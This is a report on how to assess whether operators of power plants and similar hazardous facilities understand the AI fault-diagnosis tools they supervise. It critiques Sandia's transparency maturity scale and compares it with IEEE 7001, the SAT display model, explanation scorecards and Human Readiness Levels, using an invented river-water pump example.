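# Assessing whether operators understand the AI tools they use in safety-critical work

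## What it means for an operator to understand an AI tool

Power stations, refineries and other hazardous plants have begun to use AI tools that monitor equipment, diagnose faults and recommend what to do. An operator usually makes the final decision. Here, "operator" means anyone who supervises an AI tool, or uses or acts on its output, in running a plant, vehicle or other hazardous system. Plant owners and regulators care whether operators understand these tools, because an operator who does not know when a tool fails is a weak safeguard against its failures. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined the same problem in older automation for over thirty years. AI makes the problem harder because even a tool's designers often cannot explain how it produced a particular output.

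Suppose a plant cools its condensers with river water delivered by several large pumps. An AI tool reads the pumps' vibration, motor current, bearing temperature and outlet pressure. It reports with 87% confidence a fault in the diffuser of pump B (the fixed vanes that slow the water as it leaves the impeller), and recommends stopping the pump and starting the spare. The operator can accept the recommendation, reject it, or check it, for instance by sending a colleague to listen to the pump and read a gauge that the tool does not use. Stopping a healthy pump may reduce output, while running a broken one can wreck it and, if cooling fails, force a shutdown. Suppose also that debris clogging the intake screens produces readings similar to those of a diffuser fault, so the tool often misclassifies one as the other.

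The case is invented, but it resembles real tools. Idaho National Laboratory's *VIPER* software diagnoses faults in the circulating water systems of nuclear plants by combining the votes of several models. The laboratory reports that it demonstrated the approach at two plant sites of the utility PSEG and ran user studies with the utility's experts (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) discusses adding a chat interface so that operators unfamiliar with machine learning could ask VIPER about what it shows.

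### The basic terms

Over months of use, the operator at pump B forms a mental model of the tool, an internal picture of how it works that the operator uses to explain and predict what it does. The model may be simple ("good on bearings, unreliable after storms") and still be useful, provided it is roughly right about the error boundary, the line between the cases the tool gets right and those it gets wrong, such as nights with debris.

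This operator can see the tool's inputs and outputs but not how it works, so to them it is a black box. A neural network may contain millions of numerical weights, and reading them would not help the operator understand the diagnosis. The operator can still have a useful mental model of the tool. Someone who has seen ten false diffuser alarms on debris nights can predict the eleventh without knowing anything about the weights. Any assessment of understanding has to decide how much credit to give such knowledge, because it may fail in a situation the operator has never encountered.

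Transparency is how far a given person can understand a system's workings, limits and intentions. A tool that is fairly transparent to the vendor's engineer, who can probe the network, may therefore be opaque to the operator at the panel. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, a proposal led by Sandia National Laboratories, also hold that transparency depends on user comprehension, so what a tool needs in order to be transparent depends on its intended users.

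If the operator asks why the tool gave a diagnosis, it may offer a post-hoc explanation, which software generates after the diagnosis and which may not match how the tool computed it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the software alters the inputs and records how the output changes. If a small drop in outlet pressure changes the diagnosis a great deal and a change in bearing temperature has no effect, the explanation will name outlet pressure. This only approximates the tool's reasoning. Hatherley cites work in which such methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

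Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goal when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that trust for a given task. The tool at pump B may deserve a lot of trust on bearing faults and much less on diffuser faults in the storm season, and an operator who trusts it equally on both has misjudged at least one. A formula by Stanton and Jensen, which Yamani and colleagues adopt for nuclear plants, makes plain where such misjudgements enter:

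T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

T is the trust that user u places in a system with characteristics s in context a. UTP is "user trust potential", roughly the user's general readiness to trust, and PST is the system's *perceived* trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness has no term and affects trust only through what the operator perceives, which a faulty mental model distorts.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, and it can differ from stated trust. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report on people working with AI in military and similar settings, treats trust as one of several influences on reliance, along with self-confidence, workload and task demands. An operator who distrusts the tool may still accept its advice because four other alarms are sounding. Another may check the output of a tool they trust because the procedure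 requires it. Researchers studying reliance therefore have to record what people do.

Over-reliance is accepting a system's output, or failing to check it, when it is wrong, as when the operator stops pump B because of clogged screens. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring an output when it is right, as when the operator leaves a cracked diffuser running because last week's alarm was false. The same error can lead to either. Yamani and colleagues point out that users who miss an error in a chatbot's answer may draw wrong conclusions from it, while those who notice it may trust the system less in future, presumably even when it is right.

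A good mental model should reduce both mistakes, but it does not guarantee better results. The National Academies cite conflicting studies on whether matching trust to a tool's capabilities is enough to improve performance. One explanation is that the operator and the tool may fail on the same cases. An operator who also mistakes clogged screens for a diffuser fault gains little from knowing when to doubt the tool, because their own diagnosis is wrong on the same nights.

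### Display, explanation and understanding

The information an AI tool displays, the explanation it gives and the operator's understanding are different things, though they are often confused. At pump B, the tool displays the words "diffuser fault", the figure of 87%, some trend lines and perhaps a warning that a sensor has failed. The explanation is the statement that outlet pressure weighed most in the diagnosis. The understanding is whatever the operator now believes about the tool, for example that it is right in 87 out of 100 cases like this one. That belief is unfounded unless somebody has compared the tool's confidence figures with outcomes.

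A product manual can describe an AI tool's display and explanations, but someone has to test whether the operator understands the tool. Even a faithful explanation may not produce understanding. MYCIN, an early AI program, could explain a conclusion by printing the chain of rules that led to it. The National Academies say such traces improve trust and insight, but that long ones give people more than they want to know, or reasoning they cannot follow. The committee also cites experiments in which explanations raised trust even though they carried no meaningful new information, which risks over-reliance. An operator may therefore feel better informed without having learned anything meaningful. For this reason, Sandia's four-level scale, which runs from black box to accurate mental model, requires tests with end users at its top level.

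Operators also use displays and explanations at different times. The National Academies define the transparency an operator needs as a system's understandability and predictability, and divide it into two components. "Display transparency" gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. This is narrower than transparency as defined above because it concerns only displayed information. "Explainability" provides backward-looking information on the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. In the committee's opinion, people under time pressure will decide mainly from the real-time display, and explanations will mostly improve the mental model they bring to later events. When there is time to read an explanation before acting, the display and the explanation can both affect the decision directly.

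This is a judgement by experts, and the evidence for its two parts is uneven. Researchers have tested displays in experiments. In one by Mercado and colleagues, people worked with a software agent that recommended actions. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty as well raised correct use by a further 2% and correct rejection by a further 14%. The second addition thus mostly helped people reject bad advice, which over-reliant operators tend to accept. But the committee found that studies vary widely in what they display, so nobody can yet say which items matter most. Researchers disagree about timing. Some hold that operators in demanding conditions are too busy to evaluate an AI system at all, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings.

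The pump case falls between these positions. An operator who has half an hour before the fault threatens cooling has time to read that outlet pressure drove the diagnosis and to think of the screens. An operator who has two minutes must already know that the tool is working near its limits, or see this on the display. Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, lists what an operator has to understand in such a moment: what the system knows and does not know about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will do next, and whether it can handle the conditions or the operator must step in. The usual explanation covers only why the system is doing what it is doing.

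Official documents can use "transparency" differently from the National Academies. Cyber security agencies from seven countries jointly wrote *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC), which the NSA (2025) announced on 3 December 2025. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In this guidance, explainability concerns why an AI system made a specific decision, and transparency concerns openness about how the whole system works and how its makers developed it. A vendor could meet that standard of transparency by publishing thorough documentation that no operator ever reads, yet the same tool might not be transparent at all under the National Academies' definition. The guidance is more helpful on checking AI output, which it recommends training staff to validate against alternative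 sensors, including their own senses. Good checking can partly make up for poor understanding, because a gauge reading can expose a false diffuser alarm even when the operator has no idea why the tool went wrong.

### Knowing the tool and knowing the plant

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening now, what it means and what comes next. The National Academies describe it as something people keep updating within more static and general mental models. At pump B, situation awareness includes knowing that flow is falling, that the condenser will soon lose cooling, and that the river is carrying debris. It also includes knowing the tool's present state, such as a failed sensor. The mental model of the tool is the lasting knowledge that debris causes it to make errors.

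An operator can understand the state of the plant without understanding the tool, or the reverse. One operator may follow the plant minute by minute but believe whatever the tool reports. Another may know all about the debris problem but fail to notice that the river has risen. An operator needs both kinds of understanding to make the right decision, because knowing a tool's weakness does not help someone who cannot tell when the relevant condition has arrived.

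The separation also matters for measurement. The National Academies note that situation awareness has well-developed objective measures, whereas shared mental models, which team members hold in common, are hard to measure objectively. An assessor may therefore be tempted to measure situation awareness instead, but a high score would show only that operators knew the state of the plant, not whether they could predict what the tool would do.

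### Why learning systems strain the mental model

An ordinary high-pressure trip keeps the same setpoint unless somebody changes it, so an operator can learn its behaviour once. A tool that learned from data is less stable, even if it stops learning once it is in service. One cause is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to train the tool and the data it now receives. For example, if a maintenance crew fits new pressure sensors that read slightly differently, the tool will make errors in different situations even though nobody has changed it. The usual remedy is to retrain the tool on newer data, which changes the tool itself.

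Retraining an AI tool can add errors as well as remove them. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) trained two programs to predict deaths in hospital, one on 200 examples and the other on 5,000. The second scored higher on a standard measure of quality (0.77 against 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but it failed on 60% of the cases that the first had got right. A user who had learned the first program's strengths would have been badly misled about the second.

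The same researchers tested how updates affect people, using a game with choices like those at pump B. Online workers decided whether boxes were defective with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while working out the true answer was always safe but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would only break even, and workers had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Performance improved if the update added no new errors, but if it did, teams did worse than with no update. This happened even though accepting every answer would by then have gained about a cent a round. Those teams recovered only as workers learned which boxes Marvin now got wrong.

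The workers in the game were not plant operators, and they stood to lose a few cents rather than a pump. They also learned after every round whether Marvin had been right, whereas months may pass between confirmed diffuser faults in a plant. Relearning would probably take correspondingly longer there.

Explanations may not be enough for an operator to understand a tool that has been updated. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from its predecessor on the same input. Ordinary post-hoc explanations do not address this because they cover only the current version. The problem can also arise between sites if two plants each retrain their own copy of the tool on local data. An operator who transfers from one to the other may then enter the same readings and receive a different diagnosis.

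People may also be slow to revise what they believe about a tool. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI help on grammar, travel and image questions, learned whether the AI had been right, and then stated how accurate they expected it to be in future. The stated figure did not change in 67.3% of trials. The paper cautions that this does not prove people failed to learn, because rounding or changes too small to report could produce the same pattern. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that users often keep their trust in a system when an update makes it worse.

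Endsley concludes that you "can't just train once and be done". The National Academies add that suppliers can update systems remotely with little notice to the operator, and call for research on ways to quickly tell operators what has changed. Until such methods exist, a test of operators' understanding is good evidence only for the version of the tool they used, in conditions like those of the test.

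### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the operator at pump B understands the tool, and they build on one another. Assessment scales and legal requirements come first because they set out what a plant owner would have to show. Theory comes next, since nobody can score a mental model without a definition of accuracy. Experiments then test whether people can predict an AI system's behaviour. Laboratory studies in simulated plants test whether people over-rely on it, and the researchers know exactly which outputs were wrong. Simulator studies with professional operators are more realistic, but researchers have less control over them. Researchers have little control over the evidence from working plants and accident reports, but it is the only evidence from settings where a wrong diagnosis has real consequences. How an assessor could assign a level comes last because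 the answer depends on how far results from games and simulators hold in a control room.

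## The Sandia scale from black box to accurate mental model

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works largely on nuclear weapons and national security, first presented its scale as one row of a table. *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* (Steinmetz, 2024), a poster for the government's research programme on nuclear nonproliferation, listed seven qualities that bear on whether people should trust an AI system and gave each of them four levels. Engineers call this kind of table a maturity model. Each row is a quality, each column is a level, and an assessor decides which level the product has reached on each quality.

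The transparency row runs from "black box" through "coarse mental model" and "useful mental model" to "accurate mental model". It differs in kind from most of the other rows. The robustness row, for instance, runs from "not considered" through measurement on one dimension and then several to continuous testing. An assessor can determine the robustness level from the developer's test records, but those records would not normally show what mental model a user has.

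A team of nine, again led by Steinmetz, published the full version in 2025 as the Trust Calibration Maturity Model. Calibrating trust means matching it to a system's trustworthiness. The team reduced the seven rows to five by pairing bias with robustness and safety with security. The five rows are transparency, performance characterisation, bias and robustness quantification, safety and security, and usability. The team intended the scores to accompany a system's performance figures, so that users can judge how far to trust the system and developers can set requirements and track their progress.

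### What the four levels mean

The transparency levels have the same names in the poster and the full model. The pump examples below are illustrations and do not come from Sandia.

| Level | The user's mental model | What this might mean at pump B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: the tool is a black box | The operator sees readings go in and a diagnosis come out |
| 2 | Coarse | "Good on bearings, unreliable after storms" |
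| 3 | Useful | The operator knows that clogged screens resemble a diffuser fault, and checks the screens before stopping the pump |
| 4 | Accurate, with tests on end users | The operator can say in advance which readings the tool will misclassify, and tests have confirmed it |

The criteria for the levels combine the quality of the user's mental model, how often the tool's results surprise the user, and how much access people have to the mechanism that produces the results, although the level names suggest a single quantity that increases from one level to the next. Each of the three can change without the others, but they often change together, because a person who can inspect a tool has a better chance of understanding it, and a person who understands it should be surprised less often.

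Two operators may understand the same tool differently, so they may belong at different levels on the scale. Steinmetz and colleagues partly address this by having the assessor name the intended user in advance, for example a seismic analyst. This specifies the user's profession but doesn't account for differences in experience, such as those between a newcomer and someone with ten years on the job.

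Surprise is easier to observe than a mental model, since an assessor can ask operators to log it. But it is a poor substitute because it depends on which cases come up and what the operator expected. Suppose the tool at pump B makes 100 diagnoses in a year, five of them on debris nights, and it gets four of those five wrong and everything else right. An operator who believes the tool is never wrong will be surprised at most four times, which many people would call rare, even though the operator is mistaken about exactly the cases that matter. If nobody inspects the pump after a false alarm, the operator will not notice the errors and so will not be surprised at all. Vague expectations also reduce surprise, because almost no result will surprise someone who thinks only that the tool "gets it wrong now and then".

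Access to the mechanism depends on the tool and the vendor's terms, not on who is on shift. A specialist who has a neural network's weights can alter its parts and see how the output changes, but one without them can only vary the inputs. Steinmetz and colleagues count both "effortful causal probing" and post-hoc explanations towards level 2, though neither shows that the operator understands the tool.

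At about the same time, another Sandia researcher wrote *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024). It uses "trust" for the state of the decision maker, "trustworthy" for the state of the model, and "credibility" for the technical evidence behind the model. Under these definitions, explainability is a property of the model, while an operator's mental model would belong with the decision maker. The transparency row of the maturity model therefore combines two things that Acquesta deliberately separated.

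### How an expert assigns a score

Steinmetz and colleagues want the assessor to be an expert who is familiar with the AI system. The assessor first specifies the intended user and the target task, which is the specific job people will use the tool for, and then scores each of the five dimensions separately. A tool reaches a level only if it meets every requirement of that level. A tool with several uses may need several sets of scores. The pump tool, for example, could score differently for diagnosing bearings than for diagnosing diffusers.

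Steinmetz and colleagues tell the assessor to assign the "lowest level entirely satisfied", but they cannot mean this literally. If they did, no tool that met the requirements of level 2 could score above 2, even if it also met those of level 3. Level 2 for usability requires a basic interface that meets some user needs, along with training or documentation. ChatGPT plainly has these, yet they gave it a 3.

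They must mean the highest level that the tool reaches without failing a requirement on the way up. If R(k) stands for the set of requirements at level k, the rule is:

score = the largest k for which the tool meets every requirement in R(2), ..., R(k), or 1 if it fails any requirement in R(2)

Level 1 needs no set of its own because it mostly describes something missing. For example, Level 1 on the safety and security dimension means that nobody has formally considered either.

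The strict rule suits hazardous work because a vendor cannot make up for a missing requirement by doing well on the others. But the transparency criteria cover different kinds of problems, and applying a strict rule to them together makes the scores hard to interpret. A 1 could mean that operators have no idea how the tool behaves, that it keeps surprising them, or that the vendor will not release the weights. A plant owner would respond to the first with training, to the second by limiting the tool's use, and to the third by contacting the vendor's lawyers. Steinmetz and colleagues let the assessor note any higher-level criteria that the tool satisfies, but without such notes the owner could not tell from the score which response to choose.

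The choice of assessor also matters more for transparency than for performance. An expert on the system can judge access to its workings but is badly placed to judge what operators believe about it. For example, the engineer who trained the network for pump B may never have watched a night shift use it.

### The two published examples

Steinmetz and colleagues applied the Sandia scale to ChatGPT, used to answer questions about nuclear science, and to an ensemble of PhaseNet models, which analyse seismic recordings. They gave the following scores.

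| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

The scored version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since superseded. The intended user was an analyst who reads reports to judge whether a country is keeping to its nonproliferation agreements. ChatGPT can explain its answers when asked, which counted as a level 2 feature. But OpenAI keeps the weights private, so outsiders cannot use the interpretability methods that need them. ChatGPT therefore stayed at level 1 under the all-or-nothing rule.

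This reason has little to do with the analyst. The weights would be of little use to someone who reads inspection reports, just as they would be to the operator at pump B. If OpenAI had published them, the obstacle that Steinmetz and colleagues named would have been removed, but analysts would have known no more about when ChatGPT makes mistakes. Elsewhere in their discussion, Steinmetz and colleagues remark that many users find ChatGPT's errors unexpected. They did not give this as their reason for the low score, but it would have been a better one because it concerns what users can predict.

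PhaseNet is a neural network for "phase picking", the first step in identifying a seismic event. It reads a continuous signal from ground sensors and estimates the probability that a stretch contains a particular seismic wave and not just noise. The ensemble consisted of several PhaseNet models trained on subsets of Italian data, and the spread of their results gave a measure of uncertainty. The intended user was a seismic analyst working on Italian events outside live monitoring.

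The performance score of 3 is based on figures for this task. Steinmetz and colleagues cite a recall of 0.80 ± 0.05, meaning that the system finds about 80% of the waves present. The transparency score of 2 is not based on any comparable figure. Users can access the weights and the training process, so expert users can develop a coarse mental model by experimenting, though Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that this takes intimate knowledge of the model and extensive adaptation of it. They scored usability at 1 because using the system requires knowledge of Python and PyTorch, the programming tools used to build it.

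PhaseNet's score of 2 therefore describes what a specialist could learn about it with a lot of work. That knowledge doesn't help a seismic analyst who only receives the finished list of picks. Such an analyst might well predict PhaseNet's errors less accurately than a nonproliferation analyst who has used ChatGPT every day for a year can predict ChatGPT's, yet PhaseNet's score is closer to the "accurate mental model" end of the scale.

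Nobody tested a user's understanding in either example. For ChatGPT, some of the material for a small test already existed in NuclearQA, a public set of 100 questions on nuclear science that Steinmetz and colleagues mention. A researcher could have shown analysts each question, asked whether they expected ChatGPT to get it right, and compared their predictions with its answers.

The omission stands out because the scale sets a stricter standard for performance. ChatGPT ranked 32nd on a general science benchmark and seventh on a public leaderboard, but Steinmetz and colleagues did not give it a 3 for performance, partly because nobody had measured its performance on the target task. Good results on general science did not count as evidence about nuclear science. By the same logic, a specialist's ability to probe a network should not count as evidence about what the intended user understands.

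### Problems with the criteria

The table of criteria describes the quality of the mental model that users *have*, while the accompanying text describes the quality of the one they *can develop*. An assessor can establish what model users have only by examining them, but might reasonably use the documentation, the training course and the access on offer to judge what model the tool allows them to develop.

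At pump B, the two readings could differ by a level or more if the vendor has clearly explained the debris problem with worked examples but the plant has not yet trained any operators. The operators can develop a useful mental model, but none of them has one yet. A developer deciding what to build next may reasonably care about what operators could learn, while a shift manager deciding whether to let tonight's crew act on the tool's advice needs to know what the crew understands now. The PhaseNet score follows the "can develop" reading, since it is based on what expert users could learn by experiment.

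Only level 4 requires tests with end users, so an assessor can award level 3, a "useful mental model", without asking users anything. Steinmetz and colleagues treat level 4 as aspirational, so a plant could aim only for level 3 and never have to find out what its operators believe about the tool. By contrast, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) pairs automated checks of language models with checks by people at every phase from data preparation to monitoring, but the people only judge the model, and nobody tests what they understand.

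The criteria also use words such as "rarely" and "in some cases" without giving numbers. If the pump tool raises 60 alarms a year, an assessor who takes "rarely" to mean one time in a hundred would tolerate less than one surprise a year, while an assessor who takes it to mean one in ten would tolerate six. Both could follow the instructions and still disagree about the level. It is also unclear whether all surprises count equally. Six unexpected but correct diagnoses of a worn bearing are less worrying than one false diffuser alarm that leads an operator to stop a healthy pump.

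Users can also predict a closed tool well. Suppose the vendor at pump B keeps the network secret, but the operators have three years of records on its diagnoses. They know about the debris nights and that the tool is slow to detect bearing wear in cold weather, and in a test they correctly forecast 95 of its next 100 diagnoses. If the assessor treats private weights as Steinmetz and colleagues did for ChatGPT, the tool still scores 1, a black box.

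That result has some merit, because access to the mechanism gives specialists a chance of finding failures that operators have not yet seen and lets someone other than the vendor check the vendor's account. A regulator might want that access even if every operator passed the test. These are reasons to report access as well, on its own line, but they do not justify giving the same score to a tool whose behavior operators can predict 95% of the time and one that baffles them.

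### The authors' replies and an older precedent

Steinmetz and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They accept that writing criteria to fit many kinds of AI system left the criteria partly subjective, and that no single maturity model can fit every application. They suggest using theirs to prompt and structure a conversation about what the target task requires and the resources needed to meet those requirements.

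This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing numbers as long as the model is used to guide a discussion. If the vendor, the plant owner and the shift supervisors meet to discuss the pump tool, the phrase "useful mental model" should lead someone to ask what the operators would use it for. The group can then decide what "rarely" should mean at this plant. The answer is weaker when the score is passed to people who weren't in the discussion. A regulator who reads "transparency: 3" in a safety submission cannot tell from the number what the group discussed.

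Sandia has faced this difficulty before with its Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which inspired the AI scale and assesses computer simulations of engineered systems, including nuclear weapons. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, Swiler and Knupp describe the older model as a communication tool that must include a discussion of the supporting evidence. The level summarizes that discussion and should not be reported without it. For the pump tool, the supporting evidence on transparency would have to include something about the operators, which the AI scale does not require below level 4.

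The older model also does not assess whether a simulation's predictions are accurate enough for the application (Sandia National Laboratories, 2007). Somebody has to decide separately which level a given use requires. Acquesta shows how the older model ties the level to the stakes, with low levels for early exploratory studies and the highest for certification, where a serious decision depends on the simulation itself. A plant owner could apply the same reasoning to pump B. An operator with time to check a gauge may need less understanding of the tool than one who must act at once.

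The Sandia scale's history also bears on whether experts would agree on the scores. Sandia had already revised the scale twice when *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reviewed it. Sandia made the individual elements clearer and more detailed in the second generation, and in the third it asked assessors for evidence and a judgement of how good that evidence was. Hills and colleagues report that concerns persisted about "significant inconsistencies" in approach and rigour between assessments, and about the assessments' apparent lack of impact. In response, they specified how assessors should question experts, provided training, and tried the revised model in four areas of weapons work.

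That is a discouraging precedent for the transparency scale. The older model mostly covers things an assessor can inspect, such as whether somebody has checked the code or compared its predictions with experiments. If trained specialists at one laboratory assessed those inconsistently after two rounds of revision, there is little reason to expect better agreement on whether an operator's mental model is "coarse" or "useful". Agreement could still be better, since the model for AI has fewer parts and good worked examples might clarify the terms, but nobody appears to have measured it.

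No group outside the original team seems to have published an application of the Sandia model, or compared its transparency scores with how well users can predict the systems concerned. Ogot (2025), in *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model*, discusses the model briefly while proposing an eight-level scale for how people and organisations take up AI. Ogot objects that frameworks of this type judge AI systems through "external evaluative lenses" and pay too little attention to the growing ability of those who use them. The objection is partly right about the transparency row. Its levels are named after things in the user's mind, but an outside expert assigns them and need not meet a user until level 4.

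## Other scales and legal requirements for transparency to operators

Several other scales could replace or supplement Sandia's, but each measures something different. A pump tool could score at the top of one scale because it answers many kinds of questions, and near the bottom of another because no operator has tried it. A plant owner who reads "level 4" therefore needs to know what that scale measures. European law and regulators' guidance also set expectations for what operators should understand.

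### Features for different groups of people

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades the transparency an autonomous system offers the people affected by it. It defines "autonomous" broadly enough to include medical diagnosis software and chatbots, so it would cover the tool at pump B. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which has separate scales, each from 0 to 5, for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

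For users, level 1 requires accessible information on how the system behaves in different circumstances, usually in a manual. Level 2 requires interactive training material. Level 3 requires a function that explains what the system has just done, and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if...?" In the version that *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes, level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. The user levels are not cumulative, so a vendor can provide the training material without the manual.

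Plant operators have no scale of their own and would count as users. In an example about a hospital cleaning robot, Winfield and colleagues treat the robot's operators as users and ask only for levels 1 and 2, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds.

The scale for accident investigators could also help operators. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and system outputs, and level 4 adds the reasons for high-level decisions. A plant could use such a log and its own inspection records to work out how often debris had caused false diffuser alarms.

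An assessor checks only whether each feature is demonstrably present. This is simpler than deciding whether a tool "rarely" surprises its users, as the Sandia scale requires, but it means a vendor can earn level 4 before any operator has used the what-if function. Winfield and colleagues expect such functions to help users build a mental model, but they also cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a system, and a tool would get the same level whichever effect its explanations had.

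It can be hard to tell even whether a system has a feature. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers, asking each about one of the first three user levels applied to a content moderation or credit scoring system. Four found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and the rest did not find it appropriate. A software engineer with 30 years' experience could not say whether a design met level 1 without knowing who the users were and what they needed to know. This should be less of a problem in a control room, where an assessor can name the users and their task in advance.

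### The content of displays and explanations

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model grades the information on a display. Chen and colleagues introduced it for people who work with computer agents in military command. Its three tiers correspond to the three parts of situation awareness:

- The first tier shows the system's goals and current actions. The pump tool would show that it recommends stopping pump B to prevent damage.
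- The second shows its reasoning, for example that low outlet pressure weighed most.
- The third shows projected outcomes and their uncertainty, for example how likely the pump is to fail within a day if it keeps running.

The experiment by Mercado and colleagues described earlier added information to a display in this order. But designers have not applied the tiers consistently. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report on nuclear plants, found inconsistencies even between interfaces from the laboratory that developed the model. Some designs put information from one tier in the part of the display meant for another. An assessor who knows only that a display is "tier 2" therefore cannot tell exactly what an operator sees.

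A more basic problem is that a display can satisfy every tier without giving the operator any hint that the tool has crossed its error boundary. In the pump B case, the tool could display its goal, reasoning and forecast on a debris night, and all three would rest on the same misdiagnosis.

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) grades explanations by how well they support a user's own efforts to make sense of an AI system. Its scorecard has seven levels, plus a null level for systems that explain nothing. The pump examples here are illustrations.

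1. **Surface features:** the tool highlights outlet pressure.
2. **Successes:** it shows diffuser faults that it diagnosed correctly.
3. **Failures:** it shows past false alarms.
4. **AI reasoning:** it gives the rule it used to reach the diagnosis.
5. **Diagnosis of failures:** it explains that clogged screens produce readings like those of a broken diffuser.
6. **Exploration:** the operator changes a reading and sees whether the diagnosis changes.
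7. **Interactive adaptation:** the operator gives feedback that improves the tool and its explanations, while also learning from them.

Level 3 may be the most useful to an operator because past failures show roughly where the error boundary lies. Hoffman and colleagues warn that explanations at levels 1 and 2 may build trust that is not always appropriate, and they describe examples of failure as cautionary tales.

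A system's score is the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if the explanation skips lower levels. A tool with a what-if function scores a 6 even if it never shows a past failure. Under Sandia's rule, by contrast, one missing requirement holds down the whole score. An owner cannot learn from either score whether operators have seen the false diffuser alarms.

Three members of the team used the scorecard to rate 34 AI systems from published descriptions. The first two agreed on only about half of the scores, and discussion raised this to 70%. After a third person joined and the team revised the definitions, agreement between pairs ranged from 70% to 87%, and they resolved the remaining disagreements through further discussion. Because these raters were refining the scale as they used it, independent assessors might agree less, although those assessors would start with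 clearer definitions.

A high score on this scorecard also does not show that an explanation is true. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a checklist covering how reliably explanations reflect a system's actual reasons and what its developers did to ensure this. It criticises IEEE 7001 for leaving this out. In the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, clinicians get levels 1 to 4, but the assessment does not cover how to tell whether an explanation is faithful.

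Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for visitors to a city and then to explain its recommendations. It answered many kinds of questions well, but they found no information on whether any measures ensured that its answers reflected its actual reasons. They suggest testing a system's explanations by looking for two cases where the system behaves differently but its explanation cites only features that the cases share. For example, if the pump tool attributes a diffuser diagnosis solely to low outlet pressure, but diagnoses something else at the same pressure, the explanation is incomplete. Like the scorecard, the scoresheet grades the system and does not test the operator. Only Winikoff and colleagues had used it when they published it.

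### Testing with people

Human Readiness Levels grade how far developers have designed and tested a system for human use. They complement Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA and others use to rate how mature a technology is. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) lists the nine levels from the US standard.

Levels 1 to 3 cover research on human behaviour, design guidelines and requirements. At level 4, developers complete modelling and tests of parts of the task. At level 5 they must evaluate prototypes in relevant simulations, and at level 6 they must demonstrate a mature design in a realistic simulator or the actual environment. Level 7 requires tests with representative users in the operational environment. Level 8 requires tests and approval in actual operations with the completed system, and level 9 requires successful use across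 the full range of conditions, with systematic monitoring of human performance.

Yalim and Handley adapt the levels to an AI tool that ranks maintenance jobs using records of past failures. At each level, the tool must pass a technical check and a social one. At level 4, for example, developers train the model to meet its performance targets, and maintenance staff try a prototype on part of their task. Even an accurate model cannot advance until the staff have tried it. This is a worked illustration, so it does not show that the extra checks improve results.

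Operators may perform well in such tests despite understanding the tool poorly. Suppose a crew uses the pump tool for a month of calm weather and accepts every recommendation. The crew performs well because the tool happens to be right, and nobody learns what they would do on a debris night. An assessor could add debris nights to the test and ask the crew to predict the tool's errors, but the level descriptions do not require this.

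*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, a 2022 proposal, includes nine Trust Readiness Levels for autonomous space systems, such as those that dock satellites. Level 1 requires only that the designer find the system's conceptual performance acceptable, but a system cannot pass level 5 without direct evaluation with operators. At level 9, the whole community of operators must accept and understand its performance across varied conditions, including those known to cause errors.

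Of the scales discussed here, this is the only one that explicitly requires operators' understanding in conditions where the system fails. Its weakness is that it requires acceptance and understanding together. An operator who understands the debris problem may rightly reject the pump tool's advice after a storm. Under the requirement for universal acceptance, that rejection would count against the tool's readiness, even though it is evidence of a good mental model.

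### How much operators need to understand

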